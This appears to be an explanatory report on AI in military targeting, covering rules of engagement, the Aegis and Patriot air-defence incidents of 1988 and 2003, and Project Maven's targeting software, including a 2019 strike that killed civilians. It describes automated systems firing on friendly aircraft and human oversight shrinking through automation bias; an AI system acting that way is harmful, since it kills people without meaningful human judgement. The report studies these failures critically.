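# Military AI in targeting: how human decisions change, and whether systems can adapt to new rules of engagement

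## How a strike is decided, and what rules of engagement do in it

Targeting is the work by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. Artificial intelligence, chiefly software that learns patterns from data, is now used in most of that work. Programs find objects in imagery, propose targets, pair them with weapons and guide weapons to impact. Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders from a commander or government that set when, where, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force. They can change several times in one war, so a system built under one set of rules may have to work under another. For any such system, one practical question is which human decisions it moved, shrank or removed. Another is what people must do to the software when the rules, the surroundings or the task change, how long that takes them and what they must test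 again.

### A rocket launcher beside a farm

Suppose rockets have been falling on a town, and a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under netting beside a farm. Any strike on the vehicle would follow the targeting cycle, which starts with the commander's aims, moves through finding, checking, approving and striking a target, and ends with assessing the result. American doctrine divides the cycle into six phases.

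In the first phase, before anyone has seen the vehicle, the commander states an aim (stop the rockets), sets priorities, lays down how staff must identify targets and decides who may approve a strike. In the second phase, an imagery analyst reports the vehicle, and others try to identify it by comparing the picture with intercepted radio traffic and earlier launch sites, because a folded irrigation boom under a tarpaulin can look much like a launcher from above. Detecting, identifying and locating a target precisely enough to strike it is called target acquisition. Staff also check the location against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A validation board then asks whether the launcher fits the commander's guidance, the law and the ROE. If it does, the board puts it on the target list, or on a restricted list with a condition such as a ban on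 cluster munitions.

In the third phase, specialists choose the munition, the fuze and the angle of attack, and certified staff produce a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilian harm the strike would cause. For the farmhouse, the estimate might be that the blast would bring down one wall and kill anyone in the yard. If an estimate exceeds the limit for that theatre of war, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides whether to strike. Otherwise the commander decides, and under American doctrine must not base the decision on the estimate alone.

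In the fourth phase, the commander, advised by a lawyer, approves, rejects or amends the target list, and planners assign aircraft or guns. In the fifth phase, the crew carrying out the strike still have to confirm that the launcher is there and that the family has not come home. They need positive identification, which is the degree of certainty the rules require before anyone treats an object as a lawful target. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

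All this assumes that planners have time. If analysts find the launcher on Monday and expect it to stay, planners can schedule it as a planned target. The standard timetable for American air strikes is 72 hours, because every target needs a weapon, an aircraft that can deliver it, a crew, tankers and often escorts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) trace that timetable back to the Vietnam War in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. One of them saw General Tommy Franks frustrated by it during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

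A launcher that appears at noon and may leave by one o'clock calls for dynamic targeting. Staff run a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and send one of the few aircraft that commanders keep on alert. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but staff will know less about the farm. Allies have not agreed on when identification should happen. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that positive identification falls in the execution phase only when targeting is dynamic.

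### The legal duties

Three duties under the law of armed conflict bear on the farm. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons and methods.

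The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide by four military lawyers and officers, turns these duties into a checklist of ten questions. Do orders authorise this attack? Is the launcher on a no-strike or restricted list? Does it contribute effectively to enemy action, and would destroying it now bring a definite advantage? If the strike is likely to harm civilians, do the ROE allow any such harm (the fifth question)? Would striking another target bring the same advantage with less risk? Have the attackers taken all feasible precautions, and warned civilians where circumstances permit? Would the harm be excessive? At the eleventh and last step, the attackers may strike but must keep watching in case the answers change.

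Three of those questions, the first, second and sixth, depend wholly or partly on orders and lists that a headquarters can rewrite in an afternoon. The no-strike list mixes law and policy. According to one comment on the NATO doctrine, an object may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking it can breach orders without breaching the law. Software that screens targets against the list therefore applies both law and policy, and may not show its user which one restricts a given target.

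### Rules narrower than the law

Commanders cannot use ROE to authorise an unlawful attack, and ROE usually restrict troops more than the law does. Cole and colleagues give examples of stricter standards: a higher authority may forbid an attack if staff foresee any collateral damage, forbid one if they expect harm to a stated number of people or to a class of people such as children, or order troops to disable a target instead of destroying it. Under their drafting method, commanders must assume they have no authority to take an action the ROE do not cover, except in self-defence. Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. A headquarters can also retain a rule, which means that nobody may use it until a named level of command gives specific approval.

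The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, describes rules of engagement (ROE) as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force. The American standing rules it cites dated from June 2005 and were still current in 2020. Rules for a particular mission don't last as long. Commanders are supposed to review them continually as the threat, the enemy's tactics and political guidance change. Cole and colleagues provide message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a new rule.

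Three such messages would have different results at the farm, although the vehicle under the netting would look the same to a camera in each case. A ceasefire would remove the permission to attack the launcher and leave troops able to use force only in self-defence. If a government declared a second militia hostile, that militia's trucks, which troops could not attack the day before, would become targets. A coalition partner shaken by an earlier strike might reduce the civilian harm it will accept to zero.

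### Status and conduct

Lawyers distinguish rules based on who somebody is from rules based on what somebody does. Boddens Hosang's *Rules of Engagement and Humanitarian Law* discusses these as status-based and behaviour-based targeting. Under a status-based rule, a government declares an armed group hostile and troops may attack its members and equipment wherever they find them, so they could attack the launcher's crew even while it slept. Fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds have put out of action remain protected. Under a behaviour-based rule, troops must first see a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent one. Cole and colleagues list signs of intent, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within range and passing targeting information, but warn that no list is conclusive. To identify hostile intent, troops must reasonably believe, on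 all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent.

Chris De Cock, a retired colonel and former senior legal adviser at the European Union's military headquarters, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that armies have carried peacetime rules about minimum force into wars where those rules do not belong. The confusion arises partly because "proportionality" means weighing the force used against the threat in self-defence, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage in the law of armed conflict. De Cock cites a checkpoint south of Basra in March 2003, where British soldiers shot a man who was throwing rocks and accidentally killed their own commander. The Attorney General later said the soldiers were not charged because they had acted to defend the commander. De Cock thinks this was the wrong test, because in an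 international armed conflict the question is whether the man was a lawful target. For large wars, he wants a single rule permitting attacks on declared hostile forces, with any policy limits written elsewhere in the operation plan.

His legal point about the two meanings is sound, but the proposal would only move the limits to another paragraph, and a staff officer or a programmer would still have to apply them.

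A program that recognises launchers by their shape can help a good deal in applying a status-based rule, although it cannot determine whose launcher it has found. It helps much less with a conduct-based rule, which depends on what the crew are doing over several minutes and what they seem about to do.

### What software can do in the cycle

A decision-support system gives people analyses, target proposals or options while a person authorises the strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the AI versions by six functions. Such a system ingests data of many kinds into one store, generates insights from the store for each user, enables users to build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares the store with other authorised users, and interfaces directly with existing military systems. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, for which every American combatant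 command held licences by early 2026. Applied to the launcher, the functions fall across the cycle roughly like this:

| Phase | What software can do | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and guidance | Pass the commander's priorities straight into air-planning software | Interface |
| Target development | Join drone video, radio intercepts and past launches in one record; flag the vehicle as a probable launcher | Ingest, generate |
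| Weapons and harm estimate | Model blast effects; suggest which units are best placed to fire | Generate |
| Commander's decision | Put the target, the estimate and any restrictions on one screen, and give other headquarters the same picture | Enable, share |
| Execution | After approval, format the fire order and send it to the artillery's own system | Automate, interface |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after; draft the damage report | Ingest, generate |

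Formatting a fire order that a general has already approved saves typing and removes copying errors. The "generate" entries matter more, because they supply the facts people use to answer the checklist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a report on such tools, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* accepts in its opening observations that these tools can help commanders meet their duty to assess all available information. It also says there that people must still make the legal judgements, and that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty. The same observations describe how the human role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Where people used to take part in each of several analyses, a single program can merge them into one proposal, which the officer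 at the end can only accept or refuse.

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) draws on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. A system described as "support" can still have this effect in a given headquarters, depending above all on whether the officer has the time and some independent information to disagree with it.

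### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are distinct from decision-support systems in law and in public debate. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. If software flags a launcher and a commander orders the guns to fire, the software is decision support. If a crew sends a drone to patrol a valley and it picks out the launcher and dives on it without further instruction, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The two differ only in the last step. A decision-support system may have done nearly all the earlier work, so Nadibaidze and colleagues do not assume that "support" strengthens the human role.

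A system has a human "in the loop" if it cannot strike until somebody approves that particular strike, and a human "on the loop" if it strikes by itself while somebody supervises and can stop it. The same system can have more than one mode. Operators of the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems of the 1980s, for example, could switch on a mode that engaged incoming missiles automatically. Neither term describes the quality of the supervision, since an officer who must approve each strike is in the loop whether they have ten seconds or an hour for each target.

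### Three kinds of change, three ways to adapt

Once a system is in service, the rules can change, as with the ceasefire. The environment can change, as when snow covers the fields or enemy crews start parking launchers inside hay barns. The mission can also change if a headquarters switches the same drones from finding launchers to finding supply convoys. For a learned model, a new environment or mission often means distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use, which can lower its accuracy. This problem is worse in war than in civilian life because, as the ICRC observes, adversaries behave in deliberately deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete.

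People can respond in three ways. The quickest is to change an operator setting, such as by redrawing a zone on a map, adding a name to a list or raising the confidence the software must reach before it flags a vehicle. This can take minutes, and if the developers have already tested the whole range of settings, the operators mainly need to check that the change has the intended effect. Retraining takes longer. Engineers must collect and label new examples, adjust the model and test it again in both old and new conditions, since a model that improves on snow may get worse on summer fields. Redesign changes what the system senses or how it reaches its outputs. It takes the longest, requires the most retesting and may require a new weapons review, the legal examination of a new or modified weapon.

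The work needed to adapt a system to new rules of engagement depends on how the system was built as well as on what changed. A lower limit on civilian harm may only require changing one number in a menu. A move from a status-based rule to a conduct-based one may require redesign if the software has only ever classified still pictures of vehicles. In rule-based software, engineers can find the line that encodes an old rule and change it. A learned model's criteria come from training examples, so there may be no such line to edit.

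CSET also advises commanders to specify when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, to prepare those forces to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, and to recertify units regularly. A commander can also switch the system off until engineers have updated it, if the headquarters still has enough trained people to do the work by hand.

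## Aegis and Patriot: rules of engagement as operator settings

Air-defence crews have adjusted software to fit their orders since the 1980s, when the US Navy introduced Aegis and the US Army introduced Patriot. Aegis joins a warship's radar, computers and missiles into one combat system, and Patriot is a land-based battery for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In an April 2026 policy paper, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) describes both as deterministic if-then code, meaning that the same input always produces the same output and engineers can trace why. Neither system learned its criteria from examples. Systems like these should be the most likely to let crews turn orders into settings.

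Aegis and Patriot both have automatic modes because a large raid can arrive faster than people can respond. The think tank CNAS traces the American interest in automating air defence to the kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 (*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, 2021). Crews can quickly return to manual control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

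### Who fires

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps to find and classify targets, and an operator in the loop authorises each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires without that authorisation unless the operator, now on the loop, intervenes. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

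Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners and a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many kinds of air traffic. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement already under way. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode, so it cut operators' training and let less experienced crews run the batteries. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

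### Free, tight and hold

Commanders also set a weapons control status, which determines when crews may fire. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Crews may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The criteria for identifying an aircraft as hostile matter as much as the status.

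Commanders can change a weapon control status within minutes. On 3 July 1988, the American surface-warfare commander in the Persian Gulf switched on a "missiles tight" zone at 03:34 GMT and switched it off at 03:42. But no status removes the right of self-defence, which an American crew invoked later that morning when it fired on an airliner. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats this right as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures.

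### If-then statements on a warship

Aegis crews can give the computer standing instructions, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, about tracks. A track is the computer's running record of one moving object. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists several doctrine statements that were active on the cruiser USS Vincennes the day it shot down the airliner. Censors removed some of the statements' upper limits before the report was released.

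| Statement | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation | A track is more than 5 nautical miles away | Query its transponder every minute |
| Identification | An unknown aircraft is beyond 30 miles, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots | Label it "assumed enemy" |
| First air warning | An inbound aircraft is 45 to 55 miles away, at up to 90,000 feet | Alert the operator |
| Second air warning | An inbound aircraft is 15 to 30 miles away | Alert the operator |
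| Close surface warning | An inbound vessel is 5 to 15 miles away and will pass within 2 miles | Alert the operator |

An officer can work out in advance that the identification statement will match a very high, very fast target but not an airliner. It did not match Iran Air 655, which was flying at about 380 knots and never climbed above 13,500 feet. The warning statements are harder to follow. The investigators recorded that no target triggered an alert during the engagement, which seems odd because the airliner flew inbound through the whole band from 30 miles to 15.

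### Iran Air 655

The cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The flight was 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, used the ship's tapes to compare, second by second, what the consoles had shown with what the crew remembered. According to the tapes, the aircraft stayed inside its airway, climbed steadily from take-off and answered transponder queries with the code the control tower had assigned. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at them.

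The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 because of a single signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which a ship or battery sends a query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Early in the flight, one operator briefly received a reply in a military mode that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his query at the area around the airfield, and the aiming point did not follow the airliner as it moved. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that morning, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but nobody else challenged the label.

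The reported dive is harder to explain. A petty officer reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was losing height, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. Captain Rogers had set his own display to show the gunboats, and the large screens could not show altitude in real time. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. At about ten miles he had, by one reviewer's estimate, less than a minute left to decide. He turned the firing key himself, so the automatic mode played no part. Some of the errors reached the first public account. The Los Angeles Times recalled in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that Admiral William Crowe, chairman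 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

The orders had prepared the crew to see a threat. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship could fire on an aircraft, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But the task force's directives required ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a supplement warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment. Under these instructions, an airliner could not clear itself of suspicion by flying normally. The airliner could have answered the ship's radio warnings but didn't, and Fogarty found that the warnings American ships were using did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

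Crowe and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, both reviewed the findings. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. In Crowe's view, even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained an assumed hostile, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible. He also judged that Aegis had performed as designed, and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types.

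If Crowe was right about the labels, the default label, which came from a headquarters directive, did more damage than the misread altitude. Crowe did not draw that conclusion. Crist ordered a correction to the directive, while Crowe asked for better displays, including one that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

CNAS attributes the shooting to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. This is plausible for the altitude error, because the computer had the correct altitude. A warning that the spoken reports contradicted it might have stopped the engagement, though it would not have changed the directive.

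### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The criteria for this classification combined a flight profile with the absence of an IFF reply. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

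The IFF check failed partly because the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The aircraft might still have replied in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the battery's crew had only a relayed link to their battalion headquarters and a poor picture of the airspace.

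The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft (Caplin, 2004).

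After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The precaution was sensible and needed no new software. Then, in April, radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and destroyed it, killing the pilot, whom The Register (2004) named as Nathan White.

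An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. Each setting had worked as designed, but the order was lethal in only one of the two modes. The director either did not know which mode his batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

### Training and supervision

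The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries monitoring the airspace, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

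Some invented figures show why this matters. If the batteries had two million such chances and got one in a million wrong, they would make only two mistakes. But if both mistakes led to a launch, two of the eleven objects they fired at would be friendly aircraft, which matches Hawley's count of what happened. A setting that works well when most objects in the sky are missiles can be dangerous when almost none are.

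The Board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, and that training had taught operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also blamed poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), a problem exercises had exposed many times, and weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery isolated.

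Hawley puts more weight on the crews. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army treated success at the drills as readiness. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever supervision the manual requires. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" but never defined it, and he writes that in practice little more than having someone at the console could satisfy it. He blames much of what happened on unwarranted trust in the machine, which is close to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice despite evidence that should raise doubt. Better training may not be enough, because people are poor at watching an uneventful screen for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute. Hawley doubts that anyone can do it reliably.

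### Changing the settings

Twice in a few weeks, commanders issued orders that changed how Patriot could be used. After the Tornado shootdown, they put the launchers on standby. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The second change prevented another mistake of the same kind, but it also, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Iraq happened to fire no more of them. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

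Rules based on measured quantities are easy to change and check. If an Aegis officer lowered the height in the identification statement from 55,000 feet to 40,000, engineers could replay old recordings and count every label that would have changed. They could not determine from the replay which of the newly labelled aircraft were really enemies. Patriot's software applied its anti-radiation missile criteria correctly and still classified the Tornado as a missile. Replaying recordings with one setting changed also would not reveal how that setting works in combination with another, as the order to the launchers showed. Some rules, such as those about hostile intent, involve nothing measurable, and programmers have struggled to put them into software at all.

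Changing the software itself takes much longer. The user test for one Patriot software release ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It included regression tests, which check that new software has not broken functions that used to work. Giving operators the greater control that the Defense Science Board wanted would require software changes and retrained crews.

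According to Hawley, the Army has made some of the changes. It added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still reassigned people before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

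In its 2026 paper, ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, presumably including much of what Aegis and Patriot do. Even without the exemption, a five-second minimum would not have helped in Kuwait, where the crew had about a minute. They had too little information that could have contradicted the computer, and no training that encouraged them to look for it.

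On the Vincennes, people made the decision to fire, but they misread correct data from Aegis. In Patriot's automatic mode, operators could only stop the battery from firing. Crews of either system can adapt to a new order in minutes if it requires only a different status, zone or threshold, but they should test the new setting together with the others in force and against the traffic they expect. If the classification criteria are wrong for that traffic, changing the status can keep the battery from firing, but somebody still has to rewrite the criteria.

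## Maven: from finding objects in drone video to running a headquarters' targeting

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, began by training software on drone images that people had labelled by hand, to pick out objects in video. Unlike Aegis and Patriot, which label aircraft by criteria that engineers wrote down, the software had no written criteria for recognising an object such as a truck. The programme has since produced Maven Smart System, which staff at every American combatant command use to find targets, choose weapons for them and send orders.

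### From drone video to the artillery

American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, helped bring software from the data company Palantir to Afghanistan. With the data better organised, the software showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Later, at the Pentagon, Cukor proposed using AI on the drone video. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, asked for a demonstration, and Lawfare reports that a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train the AI. In 2017 Work put Cukor in charge of a new team.

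By that December, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images, and the plan was to reach one million by January. The first algorithms also went to Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that he found allies in XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, and that the money moved from intelligence analysis towards the corps's artillery. This shift annoyed some of the people who had expected to spend the money. The corps's first experiment with Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the software was central to its targeting.

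"Maven" can therefore mean the programme, which includes the algorithms that recognise objects, or Maven Smart System, the software that people look at. Maven Smart System combines the algorithms' output with many other feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

### One detection, from yellow box to fire order

Suppose a drone passes over the farm again and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the long vehicle. The table shows what happens to that box in the software, as CSIS and Probasco describe it.

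| Step | Before | With Maven Smart System | Human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the video | Analysts watched the feed, or nobody did | A model marks possible targets | Largely removed |
| Check the label | Analysts identified what they had spotted | An analyst reviews the model's label | Kept, but quicker |
| Compare sources | Staff gathered data from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts | One map displays the sources together | Gathering merged into one view |
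| Propose the target | Staff moved the detection by hand from system to system | A user selects the box and starts a request | Choice kept, copying removed |
| Match a weapon | Staff worked out who could fire | An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or guns | Merged into a choice from a list |
| Approve the strike | The chain of command decided | The chain of command decides on screen | Kept |
| Send the order | Staff re-entered the details | The software passes them to the artillery's system | Removed |
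| Assess the result | Analysts examined the damage | Analysts use feeds and records in the same software | Kept |

Much of the work that disappeared was clerical. Cukor has said that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls staff moving detections among "eight or nine systems". A person who copies coordinates from one screen to another might notice a wrong one, but this is a poor safeguard.

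The search and the weapon match are different, because both involve judgement. An analyst searching a video decides what deserves a second look, but one who reviews only the yellow boxes drawn by the model will miss whatever it missed. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. If the software ranked only by these, it might put a nearby gun above a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb. To choose the aircraft, the officer would need to know the farmhouse was occupied and have a reason to read further down the list.

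Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The table is consistent with that, but software may have already picked out the vehicle and ranked the weapons before a person makes the final decision.

Large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions in ordinary language, now do some of the work between these steps. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support the claim about rigour and judgement.

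### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven Smart System comes from Probasco's team at CSET, which interviewed members of XVIII Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched a development exercise. Probasco reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history.

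The two numbers may not count the same groups of people. Twenty is the size of one cell, while 2,000 may include people elsewhere who supported one. The 20 presumably exclude contractors, although at least 21 companies worked on the software and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The corps tested itself in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets.

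Probasco also did not define "performance". She wrote about how the Army had developed the software, and left out operational details because the Army was still using it. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency, so by "performance" she probably meant how many targets the cell handled and how fast.

Later versions state the claim more firmly. In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000 in 2003, and credited the analysis to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS attributes the same result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. None of these versions includes a count of mistakes. If two cells each processed 100 targets in a day, and one wrongly approved two while the other wrongly approved ten, they would score the same on this measure.

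The comparison is still decent evidence that the software saves a lot of labour. Even if it let 20 people do the work of only 400, few headquarters would give it up. Critics worry about the pace that such savings permit. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. With 20 people, that leaves an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to look at the target, they get an average of 24 seconds each.

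### What would happen to the 72-hour cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also went through the 72-hour timetable for air strikes stage by stage, to see where software like Maven's could help.

The study sets aside the first 12 hours, when commanders issue guidance. Staff spend the next 24 developing and ranking targets, mostly in spreadsheets and slides, and each headquarters may hold a different version. This is dangerous when the rules change. If one office moves a building to the no-strike list and a planner elsewhere works from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb a place that orders now protect. A single shared record would greatly reduce this risk and would need little AI. It may be the study's most useful proposal for anyone who has to apply new rules quickly.

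The next stage takes 30 hours and overlaps with the stages before and after it. Planners choose weapons, then divide aircraft, crews and tankers among the missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can choose the weapons reliably. Dividing up the aircraft is more like scheduling parcel deliveries, for which good algorithms exist. A computer could produce a first plan in minutes, and with human review the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Writing the orders takes another six hours, which automation would cut to the time people need to check them.

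Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the missions begin, because adding one target can take aircraft and tankers away from many others. Software could also make late changes easier by working through the consequences and offering options.

These are expectations, since nobody has built the system. The main obstacle is access to the data, much of which sits in individual units' files. The study also describes several risks. Commanders who see the software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements require. Officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the software has done it. Image classifiers can also report a wrong answer with high confidence.

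A headquarters that saved ten hours could use some of them to recheck who lives near each target. It could also use all ten to strike sooner, and would have good reason to do so against an enemy who moves his launchers.

### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo.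 The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book about the programme.

On this account, the software detected a vehicle, as its developers had built it to do, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. The box around the vehicle could not show that the men inside had bought coffee on the road and were going home. During a raid, with most of the other cameras pointing elsewhere, somebody had to decide that the vehicle was a threat.

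If the tool had not detected that vehicle, the commander might never have had to decide what to do about it. A tool that finds more objects creates more occasions to use force, and each time people need enough information to tell a threat from a passer-by. The detection could also have served as a warning that civilians might be on the road.

### Somalia before and after Maven

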